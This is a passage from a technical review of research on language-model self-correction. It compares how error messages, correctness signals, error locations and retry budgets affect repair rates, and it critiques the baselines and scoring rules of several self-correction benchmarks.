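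Gehring and colleagues then gave the trained models test results from an incorrect program for an unrelated problem, but still stopped each conversation when a program passed the real public tests. The models were less likely to solve a problem in a single conversation, so they had been using the content of the real messages. But the chance that at least one of ten final programs was correct fell only slightly. Even with useless messages, the models could reach many of the same solutions by writing varied programs until one passed the public tests.

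This kind of swap works only if the substitute message differs from the original. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) describes a similar theorem-proving control that replaces each error message with a wrong one of the same general type and similar length. For 37 of the 137 problems given to one model, the "wrong" message was identical to the right one.

### Advice that works before any failure

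In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tried several substitutes with a simulated robot arm. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote Python programs to lift a cube or stack one cube on another. When a program failed, the software assigned the failure one of 14 labels and looked up a short, fixed text for that label. For example, if the robot lifted the cube and then dropped it, the text included an instruction not to open the gripper after lifting. The simulator then reset the scene, and the model wrote a new program without seeing the failed one.

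All the methods below started from the same 252 failures and allowed up to five retries:

| What the retry prompt added | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 172 (68.3%) |
| Advice for the actual failure label | 215 (85.3%) |
| Advice for a different failure label | 217 (86.1%) |
| One fixed text for each task | 217 (86.1%) |
| Rules copied from elsewhere in the prompt | 154 (61.1%) |
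| Advice for the actual label, plus the failed program to edit | 54 (21.4%) |

Advice about a different failure helped the model as much as advice about the actual one, which suggests that the model didn't need a diagnosis. However, given the margin of error, matching advice could still be up to about 5 points better.

The different-label test is weaker than it looks, because different labels can come with nearly the same advice. The texts for a missing grasp, a failed grasp and a grasp in the wrong place all tell the model to move the gripper to the object's center and then close it. The fixed text has a similar problem. Aphale and Singh chose the text for the most common suitable failure label on each task, so it probably matched many of the failures.

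Better evidence comes from giving the model the fixed text before its first attempt, when there was no failure to diagnose. On 700 new scenes, this raised first-attempt success from 19.3 to 36.9 percent. After up to six attempts, the model had succeeded on 92.4 percent of the scenes, compared with 90.1 percent when the same text came only after failures and 73.1 percent with blind resampling. The first-attempt prompt also contained a longer general instruction and a false statement that an earlier attempt had failed, so the fixed text may not account for the whole first-attempt gain. Still, the model clearly didn't need to fail first to benefit.

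These results suggest that feedback helps by giving general task guidance. The model often left out or misplaced a step in a routine that hardly varies from scene to scene, and a short reminder of the routine helped no matter which step it got wrong. Extra text alone wasn't enough, since copied rules did worse than blind resampling. In an earlier version of the experiment, a placebo with generic instructions did 29.8 points worse than resampling. Asking the model to edit its failed program did worst of all, which fits the anchoring that *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found in small models.

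General guidance can also be wrong for a particular task. When the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, advice to grasp objects at their center lowered recovery from 39 of 40 failures to 33. A larger model may also already produce the routine without advice. With Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, advice and blind resampling recovered the same 52 of 55 stacking failures.

### A list of valid moves

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, studied the parts of an error message in a different setting: 50 short text adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "go east". A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game ran the plan from the start. If the plan failed, the model saw it again with some feedback and could write another, up to four plans in total.

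| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 14 of 50 games won | 8 of 50 |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus the valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus the valid commands, in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

Full feedback in labeled fields raised Qwen's success rate by 44 points and Llama's by 42. Most of the gain came from the list of valid commands. Pointing out the error's location helped little, and prose worked about as well as labeled fields.

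In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The plan failed because the chest was already open. The feedback narrowed an enormous number of possible commands to a list of 12 that would work at that point, including the exact command for taking the spork from the chest. The model used that command in its next plan and won. The list also showed that the chest was open, since a command to close it is valid only then.

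A program that picked commands from the list at random would also win some games. Ray and Goyal didn't test one, so we can't tell how much of the models' success came from choosing well. Huang and colleagues made this comparison on five-option questions, using a random guesser.

This baseline also differed from blind resampling because, after a failure, the model saw its rejected plan and a bare error message. In the main experiment, which ran the model at temperature zero, retries helped very little. Qwen won 8 games with its first plan and only 6 more with retries. Temperature zero doesn't explain the gap between the baseline and full feedback, because in a smaller test at temperature 0.3, Qwen won 17 of 60 runs with the error message and 44 of 60 with full feedback in labeled fields. But a model that never saw its failed plan might have done better than this baseline.

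### Going back to the suspected mistake

The robot programs and game plans were short enough to rewrite from scratch. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied longer runs, in which several language-model agents with different roles worked together on web tasks. They ran three such systems on 200 tasks each and collected 536 failures.

When someone reruns a whole task, the new run may succeed because the agents happened to take another route and never met the original problem. Luan and colleagues avoided this by replaying each failed run up to a chosen step. During the original run, their software had recorded every request to a model or tool, along with the response. In the replay, the system started again, and the software checked that each request matched the recorded one and returned the recorded response, so everything before the chosen step was the same as in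 the failed run. At that step, the software added a repair instruction and let the agents continue live.

Everything after the chosen step is still a new attempt, which could succeed by luck. As controls, Luan and colleagues also went back to a random step or to the last step, with a general instruction to check that step and correct any problem.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired, of 536 |
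|---|---|---|
| Return to a suspicious step, with a description of the problem | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |
| Full rerun | up to 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Full rerun with self-reflection | up to 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Return to a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Return to the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |

The controls show that replay and an extra attempt can't explain the result. But unlike the controls, the targeted method chose a suspicious step and gave an instruction that described the symptom and quoted evidence from the run. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the chosen step from that of the instruction. Giving the general instruction at the suspicious step would have separated them.

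All the runs used temperature zero, but their outcomes still varied a great deal. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can respond differently from one call to the next, and so can a live website. This variation matters because full reruns could be an unfairly weak baseline if they tended to repeat the same failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, points out that this is likely at temperature zero, since clearing away a failed attempt restores the context that produced it. Here, the reruns had a real chance of ending differently, though a higher temperature might have improved their chance of success.

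The call counts raise a more serious doubt about the baseline. Full reruns fixed 37 failures and were attempted three times on each of the other 499, so there must have been at least 1,534 reruns. Luan and colleagues count only 1,021 API calls for them. Either the count is incomplete or many reruns ended before the agents called a model, in which case the 6.90 percent baseline is too low. The rerun prompts also asked for only a final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from browsing.

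To choose which step to repair, Luan and colleagues used a set of rules and a language-model judge, without access to the correct answer or the grader's verdict. Human annotators had already marked where each run went wrong, which could have served as a kind of answer key, but the researchers used those marks to choose the replay point only in a separate test of whether replay reproduces failures. The annotations could still have influenced the repairs indirectly. The rules look for the same four kinds of symptom that the annotators labeled, the researchers set the scoring weights by hand, and they tested the method on the same 536 failures.

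### Diagnosis by another model

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of feedback on simulated customer-service tasks, in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database. Qwen3.7-max, a 2026 model from Alibaba, failed 123 of 261 tasks. It then retried each failed task up to three times, stopping at the first success.

After each failed run, AgentTether builds a graph of the steps that depended on one another and marks the unusual ones. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses this graph to identify the cause of the failure, and the system turns the diagnosis into guidance for the next run. The full system also monitors that run and reminds the agent of the guidance when it departs from it.

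| Method | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 (43.09%) |
| The grader's overall assessment | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 (39.02%) |
| Reflexion | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 (44.72%) |
| AgentTether without reminders | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 (60.16%) |
| Full AgentTether | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 (69.11%) |

Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on its own failures, repaired only two more tasks than blind retry. The full AgentTether system repaired 32 more, 27 of them in banking, where the tasks were longest and had the strictest rules. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern in banking: the repair rate was about 17 percent with blind retry and 65 percent with the full system.

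Part of this gain could come from the grader, because AgentTether's guidance uses the grader's evidence about how a run failed. If that evidence includes the actions the grader expected, it leaks part of the answer key. But the grader's overall assessment didn't help by itself. When Zhao and colleagues removed the component that learns from successful runs which steps are unusual, repairs fell from 85 to 57, close to blind retry, although the rest of the system still had the grader's evidence. This suggests that finding the right part of the failed run mattered.

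The experiment doesn't show that the diagnosis had to match the failure, because Zhao and colleagues didn't try guidance from a different failed run. Banking tasks share many rules, so a reminder to use the "savings-eligible source account" could help with several of them, just as the fixed text did with the robot. The gain also isn't self-correction by Qwen, since DeepSeek supplied the diagnosis.

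Guidance at the start of a run produced 11 more repairs when reminders were added. Without reminders, half of the retries had violated the guidance by the thirteenth tool call. The timing and placement of a message can therefore matter as well as its content. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) likewise found, across 13 open models, that recovery after the same error message can vary with the message's position and how much of the conversation remains.

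### An error report that beats restarting

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that details of a particular failure can help. In the study, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote general rules for steering a robot through a grid. The robot had to visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculated how likely the rules were to fail.

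The feedback listed situations in which the robot was likely to fail, the rule that applied in each, and the immediate risk of each possible move, but never the best move. In one case, a rule allowed the robot to move down even though it might slip into the obstacle's path. The feedback showed that this move was risky, and the model added a condition to exclude risky moves.

Rules written with feedback met every requirement on 91.3 percent of new, randomly generated grids. With independent restarts and about the same number of model calls, the figure was 77.0 percent, hardly better than the 76.2 percent for a single attempt. Restarts raised success from 50 to 75 percent on the grids for which the model wrote the rules, but that improvement didn't carry over to new ones. Arya and colleagues didn't test mismatched feedback either, and the list of risks also helps narrow the choice of moves.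 Still, the model had to turn a report about one situation into a rule that worked in others, which is hard to explain as guessing from a list.

### Four kinds of information

Feedback in these experiments supplied up to four kinds of information. Here is an invented message of each kind for the gift-bag problem, in which the model answered 18 dollars instead of 24:

| Kind of information | Example |
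|---|---|
| Stop signal | "18 dollars is wrong." |
| General guidance | "In problems like this, apply each discount only once." |
| Narrowing of the options | "The answer is 12, 18 or 24 dollars." |
| Diagnosis of this failure | "You had already removed the absent friends when you multiplied by 0.75." |

*LLF-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for learning from feedback in words, divides feedback differently, into five types: a performance rating, explanations of good past actions, explanations of bad past actions, suggestions of actions to take, and suggestions of actions to avoid. These types don't separate general guidance from diagnosis, since advice about a future action could be either.

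A signal to stop at a correct answer helps even a model that resamples without using its failed attempts. General guidance doesn't depend on the failed attempt, so a developer could put it in the first prompt. Feedback that narrows the options makes a lucky guess more likely. A diagnosis helps only if it fits the model's own mistake and the model can act on it, as GPT-4 did in Blocksworld when the verifier identified the first impossible move.

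One message can do several of these jobs. On a true-or-false question, "wrong" is a stop signal that also leaves only one possible answer. The robot advice worked mainly as general guidance, though it looked like a diagnosis because the software chose it to match the failure. AgentTether's messages may combine diagnosis with general guidance about banking rules. The placebo studies of code repair suggest that small models often gain little from even an accurate error report.

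## Can a correctness signal separate finding an error from fixing it?

Telling a model which of its answers are wrong spoils a test of self-correction, but researchers can do it deliberately to diagnose why self-correction fails. When a model revises by itself and its score doesn't rise, it may have missed its errors, or it may have noticed them and failed to fix them. If researchers tell the model which answers are wrong, it can't miss any, so any answer that stays wrong is one it failed to fix.

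The repair rate under a correctness signal needs a baseline, because answering again from scratch would also correct some wrong answers. Showing a model its failed answer helps only if the model then corrects more errors than it would with fresh attempts or, on multiple-choice questions, by guessing among the remaining options.

An experiment like this estimates the ceiling on the accuracy the model could reach, with the same prompt and number of retries, if it recognized every error. Accuracy without the correctness signal also depends on how many errors the model notices and how many correct answers it wrongly rejects, so the experiment can't predict it.

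### One bit per question

Tao and colleagues ran this diagnostic on five models with 709 questions from the MalAlgoQA test. Each question shows a mathematics problem and a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and asks which of four explanations leads to that answer. After each first response, right or wrong, the model got the notice described earlier, which revealed only whether the response was correct.

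The baseline, which Tao and colleagues call a random reshuffle, is the guesser from earlier that picks among the other three options and repairs a third of the wrong answers. Their published rates, averaged over ten runs, imply roughly these numbers of questions:

| Model | Wrong at first | Repaired with the signal | Repaired by a guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 177 | 30 (17.1%) | 59 |
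| Llama 3.1 405B | 159 | 27 (16.8%) | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 47 (33.4%) | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 121 | 45 (37.2%) | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 15 (41.3%) | 12 |

Mistral and Llama did much worse than the guesser. Tao and colleagues conclude that the two strongest models could genuinely correct errors, but Claude beat the guesser by only about five questions and DeepSeek-R1 by about three. Ten runs reduce the effect of randomness in the models' answers, but they all use the same questions, and a different set could easily erase gaps this small.

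A model can also repair fewer errors than the guesser but more than a fresh attempt would. Suppose a model would choose the same wrong option again nine times out of ten. A fresh attempt would then repair at most a tenth of such errors, so a repair rate of 17 percent would be an improvement. Tao and colleagues had each model answer the whole test again without seeing its first response, but they don't report how often those fresh answers repaired the original errors.

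### Where the gain came from

The models scored higher when they revised with the signal than without it. The gains ranged from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 gained the least partly because it had few errors to fix.

Some of this gain came from leaving correct answers alone. Llama scored 75.7 percent when it revised without the signal and 81.6 percent with it, a difference of 5.9 points. With the signal, it repaired 16.8 percent of the 22.4 percent it had missed, which added only 3.8 points. Even if Llama repaired nothing without the signal, about 2 points must have come from keeping more of its correct answers. It probably did repair some errors without the signal, in which case keeping correct answers accounts for more of the gain.

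The models kept 97 to 99.9 percent of their correct answers, but the small losses mattered because the models started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Claude abandoned 2.7 percent of the answers it had just been told were correct. This lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points, about a third of what its repairs had added.

Without the signal, the models could still detect some of their errors. On MalAlgoQA, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. When they had to infer a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Whether detection or repair was the weaker step varied with the task and the model, so Tao and colleagues don't blame either alone. They also tested two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, whose accuracy fell slightly when revising without the signal, but report no results with the signal for either.

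In this experiment the stronger models repaired a larger share of their errors, but Li found the reverse when models revised without outside help. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku fixed their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. Selection could produce the same pattern even if the models revise equally well. A strong model has already solved the problems it had a good chance of solving, so a fresh attempt at the rest would also usually fail. Repair rates are therefore hard to compare across models unless each model has its own baseline of fresh attempts.

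### A bare verdict against fresh attempts

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared retrying after a bare failure notice with making fresh attempts, using the same model. In one condition, the model made up to five attempts, seeing all its earlier ones and learning only that each had failed. In the other, it made five independent attempts. A task counted as solved in both conditions if any attempt passed, so the oracle gave neither an advantage in scoring.

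On programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate was 17 to 26 percentage points higher with the notices than with independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the notices changed the solve rate by at most 3.3 points. This may be partly because Qwen often returned the same program when asked to revise it. Across the programming runs, 48 percent of its revisions were identical to the previous program, compared with 6 percent for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet.

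Sonnet's result is the strongest evidence here that a model can repair its own work once it knows the work is wrong. The programming tests had only 45 and 40 problems, but the gap is large. Small models showed the opposite effect, doing worse when they saw their failed programs. Yen and colleagues credit Sonnet's ability to reason about why its code failed. It's also possible that Sonnet's independent programs resembled one another, and that being told of a failure helped mainly by making it try something else.

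The advantage didn't carry over to questions that require specialized knowledge, which a grader marks against a list of requirements. On these, the notices helped by only about 1 point on average across six models. Yen and colleagues also found that the best later answer met 34.4 percent of the requirements the first answer had failed when models received failure notices, and 36.5 percent when they made independent attempts. The share rose to 73.8 percent with criticism from a model that could see the grading list, but was only 36.8 percent with criticism from one that couldn't. The models could therefore fix many of these failures when they learned what was missing, so a low repair rate after a bare notice understates what they can do with better information.

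### Giving the model the right answer

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan gave small models much more than a correctness signal. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it its reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint of one to three sentences that would have helped. The software rejected hints that contained the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint.

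Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. In the control described earlier, where the model was told only that its previous answer was incorrect, it rose by 2.45 points. More than half of the gain therefore required no explanation of the error.

The difference of about 2 points is a rough estimate of what the hints added. The control covered 31 of the 40 combinations of model and test, and one model, Gemma 2 2B, accounted for about two-fifths of the control's total gain. The control prompt asked for only the final answer, which may have discouraged the models from working through the problem again. Neither condition had the models simply try the problem again from scratch. Only wrong answers went back to the models, so neither condition could lower the score.

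Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its mistake when given the correct answer is unlikely to explain it without the answer. That seems right, but their test also requires the model to turn its explanation into a short hint that doesn't reveal the answer. A model could understand its error and still write a poor hint, so the low gain doesn't set a firm upper limit on how well models can fix their errors.

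### Supplying the location of the error

An oracle can also tell the model where it went wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023). They collected step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of reasoning task. Most of these solutions ended in a wrong answer. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution, except on one task where a program did most of the marking. Models were poor at finding these mistakes themselves. The best, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9 percent of cases.

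PaLM 2 then tried to repair its own solutions. The software kept the steps before the marked mistake and had the model write a new version of the faulty step, with up to eight tries to get one that differed from the original. The model then completed the solution from there. As a control for lucky redraws, Tyen and colleagues repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right:

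| Task | From the true mistake | From a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the mistake's location roughly doubled the repair rate on most tasks, and Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. The control supports this conclusion by showing that redrawing an arbitrary step can't explain the whole gain. But it is a weak comparison. If the random step comes after the mistake, the mistake stays in the solution, and if it comes before, the software pushes the model to replace a correct step. Tyen and colleagues didn't test a complete restart, which would have avoided both problems.

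Between 56 and 82 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the error's true location, so failures of repair may also be common. And a model can repair an answer without understanding the mistake, because it only has to continue from a correct beginning. Samanta and colleagues call the success "perhaps unsurprising" for this reason.

The method could also turn right answers into wrong ones, because some solutions reached the right answer despite a mistake. On the shuffled-objects task, reworking these solutions lost 6.7 percent of the correct answers. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50 percent accuracy would rise to 68.6 percent, while one starting at 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent.

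*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's work even when they could see the reference solution. A model that knows the right answer, and even a correct way to reach it, may therefore still fail to find the faulty step.

### Letting the model find the faulty step

In the experiments by Samanta and colleagues, the oracle indicated only that the final answer was wrong, and the model had to choose the step to return to. This tests more of the correction process than telling the model where the error is. On GPQA, a four-option science test, the largest gain was for Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy rose from 20 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 63 percent. A majority vote over ten independent answers scored 23 percent.

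In that comparison, the correction loop is told after every attempt whether its answer is correct, while the vote has to pick an answer without that information. The like-for-like baseline is pass@10, which Samanta and colleagues could have calculated from the same ten answers. For a model with 20 percent accuracy, pass@10 could be anywhere from 20 percent, if the model always solves the same fifth of the questions, to 89 percent, if it has a 20 percent chance on every question.

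Guessing by elimination, as calculated earlier, gives another comparison:

| Method, starting from 20% on GPQA | Uses the key | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over ten answers | No | 23% |
| Returning to a faulty step | Yes | 63% |
| Random elimination, one retry | Yes | 46.7% |
| Random elimination, two retries | Yes | 73.3% |

The model's 63 percent falls between the scores that random guessing would reach after one retry and after two, although the model's correction loop often ran for many more. The eliminating guesser has an advantage because it never repeats a guess, whereas the model continued from the steps it had kept, without a record of which answers had been rejected. But a guesser without a memory would also overtake the model, as shown earlier.

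On AIME, where eliminating wrong answers doesn't help, the same model scored 12 percent with the correction loop and 28 percent with a majority vote over ten answers. The vote can only be right if at least one of the ten answers is right, so pass@10 must have been at least 28 percent. Fresh attempts checked against the same answer key would therefore have beaten the loop. For the other seven models, the loop matched or beat the vote on AIME, but without pass@10 we can't tell whether it beat fresh attempts.

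Some of the reported improvement also came before any correction. Writing one separate step at a time raised the first-attempt AIME score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, from 21 to 61 percent, and the correction loop then added 11 points. A fair baseline would use the same step-by-step format for its fresh attempts.

Samanta and colleagues also tested a version in which the model quoted the faulty passage from ordinary reasoning instead of naming a numbered step. With the same oracle, Llama 3.2 3B reached only 22 percent on GPQA in this version. However, across the tests, this version generated an average of 253 tokens per problem during correction, compared with 2,904 for the numbered version. The token counts were closer for larger models. For the two largest models in the token comparison, the numbered version used fewer tokens and still scored higher, although it also started from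 better first answers.

The restarts provide more direct evidence that location matters. Three stronger models judged where each solution first went wrong. New attempts succeeded two to four times as often when the model had gone back far enough to remove that error. Problem difficulty may explain part of this gap, since an error in an easy problem is probably easier both to locate and to fix. A random-step control like Tyen and colleagues' would help separate the effect of location from that of difficulty.

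### The same models without the signal

Samanta and colleagues also had the models check their own answers. On GPQA, the eight models' average accuracy was 40 percent before correction, 66 percent with the oracle and 43 percent with self-checks. The self-check result relied on a safeguard that restored the first answer if the model never accepted a correction. A single self-check caught 68 percent of wrong answers but approved only 67 percent of right ones. Without the safeguard, the correction loop made 10.9 percent of initially correct answers wrong and fixed 6.2 percent of wrong ones.

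*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured error detection and repair separately, without an oracle. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. The model always chose the most probable token, so repeating the original question would have produced the same answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answer to 79.2 percent on the second.

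Gemma approved 98 percent of its correct answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. It changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27 percent of those it had approved. In both groups, about a third of the changed answers were right. Flagging an error made Gemma much more likely to revise the answer but hardly affected whether the revision was correct. Its stated confidence didn't predict success either, and a statistical probe of its internal activations predicted it only somewhat better than chance.

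If Gemma had revised every wrong answer with the same success rate and left every correct one alone, its accuracy would have reached about 83 percent. On that estimate, perfect detection would roughly double the gain but leave two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. The true accuracy could be lower, because the errors Gemma accepted may be harder to fix than the ones it changed. Kumaran and colleagues could test this by telling the model which answers were wrong.

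## How do current self-correction benchmarks handle feedback and retries?

A benchmark compares models using a fixed set of problems and a fixed scoring procedure. If the procedure allows retries, the meaning of the score depends on who decides whether to retry, what the model learns before retrying, when retries stop, which answer is scored, whether the results show correct answers becoming wrong, and how well the model would have done with the same budget but no correction.

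Recent benchmarks differ on all six. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark for comparing 11 published correction methods. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) plants errors in a model's output and checks whether the model fixes them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests revision with and without feedback on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests reasoning from unfamiliar rules, and *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests long programming tasks, but both include a self-correction test. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of giving feedback and tests it on existing benchmarks.

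| Benchmark | Who triggers a retry | What the model learns | When the loop ends | Which answer counts | Right-to-wrong changes | Equal-budget baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | The grader, apparently for wrong answers only | That its answer is incorrect | At a correct answer or after four retries | The latest | Ruled out if only wrong answers get a retry | None |
| CorrectBench | Depends on the method | Depends on the method; Reflexion's prompt announces a failure | Depends on the method | The final answer, or any of k programs | Given for two methods | None, but gives token and call counts |
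| RefineBench | The model if unguided, the grader if guided | Nothing if unguided, the failed criteria if guided | After at most five turns | The latest | Headline results give net change | Guided and unguided runs have the same turn limit |
| In-Place Feedback | A feedback program with the answer key | Where the error is and how to fix it | After at most nine rounds of feedback | Any correct answer so far | Given for single cells of a logic puzzle | Ordinary comments over the same number of rounds |
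| LongCLI-Bench | The test software | Its test results | After three turns | The code after each turn | Given for features that already worked | Three independent runs |
| Self-Correction Bench | Nobody, since the model continues one answer | Nothing | When the model stops writing | The final answer | Can't occur, since every start is wrong | The same error in a user's message |

### A failure notice under another name

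Ma and colleagues gave 16 models up to four retries on KOR-Bench, a set of 1,250 questions that require applying newly written rules, such as an invented arithmetic operation or a modified cipher. Before each retry, the model received the message "Your answer is incorrect, please check your answer and provide a correct one." Accuracy rose by an average of 10.36 points.

Ma and colleagues don't say outright that only wrong answers got this message, but their definition of the correction rate implies it. They divide the number of problems corrected in a round by the number still unresolved from the previous round. This is the round success rate, and it makes sense only if solved problems aren't retried.

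Their published scores let us estimate roughly how often fresh attempts would need to succeed to match the gain from retries. The 16 models averaged 43.8 percent on the first attempt and gained 10.36 points over four retries, so they repaired about 18 percent of their wrong answers. Blind resampling would do as well if each new attempt had a 5 percent chance of solving a problem that the model had missed. That rate is low, but Ma and colleagues didn't run fresh attempts, so we can't tell whether the notice helped.

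Telling a model its answer is wrong reveals the most on multiple-choice questions about fictional worlds, in which the right answer follows from the story and differs from the answer in real life. GPT-4o got 92.0 percent of these questions right and gave the real-life answer to another 4.8 percent, more than half of its errors. Telling it that such an answer is wrong removes the most tempting wrong option. Across models, 44.05 percent of the wrong answers in this category became right on the first retry, the highest rate of any category. Random guessing among the remaining options would correct 33 percent on a four-option question and 50 percent on a three-option one. But these questions can't explain much of the overall gain, because the 16 models already averaged 87.6 percent on them, and even correcting every error would have added only about 2.5 points to the total.

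Ma and colleagues also report that most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and they call two rounds optimal in their abstract. But the success rate falls from round to round under blind resampling too, and a third round can't lower the score when solved problems leave the loop. "Optimal" can therefore only mean that later rounds aren't worth running.

This seems to be a sound test of how models respond to a failure notice, apart from the missing baseline. Its name is misleading, though, because the grader found every error. Ma and colleagues deserve credit for printing the exact prompt and defining their rate, since readers couldn't otherwise have worked out what the test measured.

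### Eleven methods and one starting score

CorrectBench samples about 100 problems from each of seven existing tests, which cover common sense, mathematics and programming. Tie and colleagues divide the correction methods into intrinsic ones, external ones that use tools such as web search, and ones that require extra training. They compare each with a plain prompt and with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step.

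Tie and colleagues classify a method as intrinsic if it uses no tools, but a method without tools may still rely on an answer key. In a printed run of RCI, the model reviews an answer that was already correct, so the key evidently didn't end that loop. Reflexion's prompt, by contrast, includes the sentence "You were unsuccessful in answering the question", and in a printed run the software responds to the first answer with "Answer is CORRECT". The appendix gives one set of prompts for Reflexion, yet Tie and colleagues list the version without tools as intrinsic.

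That version averaged 67.6 percent on GSM8K across the models, compared with 86.5 percent for the plain prompt. The lower score doesn't rule out a stop-on-success rule. Such a rule can't take a method below its own first attempt, but the plain prompt isn't Reflexion's first attempt. Reflexion makes the model answer through a series of thoughts and commands, and in the printed run the software rejected two commands as invalid before it accepted an answer. This awkward format could have lowered the score before any correction took place.

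The same mismatch can reverse a result. RCI begins with the instruction to think step by step, so chain-of-thought prompting is a closer match to its first attempt than the plain prompt:

| Test | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | RCI | RCI against plain | RCI against chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 87.0% | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| HumanEval | 72.7% | 60.1% | 67.5% | −5.3 | +7.4 |

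Whether RCI seems to help depends on the baseline. On GSM8K, it looks harmless compared with the plain prompt but harmful compared with chain of thought, while on HumanEval it looks harmful compared with the plain prompt but helpful compared with chain of thought. Scoring each method's own first answer would have shown whether revising it helped. Tie and colleagues praise chain of thought as competitive and light on compute. It does need only one model call, but it scored below the plain prompt on five of the seven tests.

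For programming, the benchmark uses pass@k but doesn't specify k. With k = 1, it would be ordinary accuracy. If k counts the successive programs in a correction loop, a model gets credit for a correct program even if the next revision breaks it, and the gain on HumanEval would partly reflect the extra attempts.

Among the methods that need no extra training, the largest reported gains are on GPQA, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6 to 40.7 percent. Random guessing among GPQA's usual four options should score 25 percent, yet with the plain prompt Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.5 percent and Qwen2.5 72B scored 9.9. Perhaps the models had to answer without seeing the options. Qwen2.5 7B started at 10.3 percent when Choi and colleagues removed them. If the options were hidden, more than doubling the score without outside help would be extraordinary. Or perhaps the grading software couldn't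 read many of the first answers, and revision mostly fixed their format. This result needs an explanation before it can count as evidence that self-correction helps most on hard questions.

With 100 questions and 80 percent accuracy, a single model's score has a standard error of 4 points. Averaging over models removes only some of this noise because every model answered the same questions. Many of the reported gains are smaller than 5 points.

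Tie and colleagues report right-to-wrong changes for two methods, which few comparisons of this kind include. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise sets of right and wrong answers, apparently collected from several models. With CoVe, which writes and answers questions to check its draft, Claude corrected 40.8 percent of the wrong answers and made 7.5 percent of the right ones wrong. Tie and colleagues present this as effective correction with few mistakes. At Claude's own starting accuracy, however, CoVe would barely raise the score. On AQuA, Claude started at 81.3 percent, and CoVe's rates for that test (36.0 percent of wrong answers corrected, 8.0 percent of right answers made wrong) imply a final score of 81.5 percent. On HotpotQA, the implied change is from 88.3 to 88.5 percent. RARR, which looks up evidence on the web, does better, with an implied rise from 81.3 to 87.0 percent on AQuA.

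A more basic flaw is that Tie and colleagues tested three trained methods on four different models but give only one baseline score per test. They report that SuperCorrect, applied to a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, gained 27.6 points on GSM8K over a baseline of 56.8 percent. They use the same baseline for versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, so much of the gain could come from choosing a model that was already better at mathematics.

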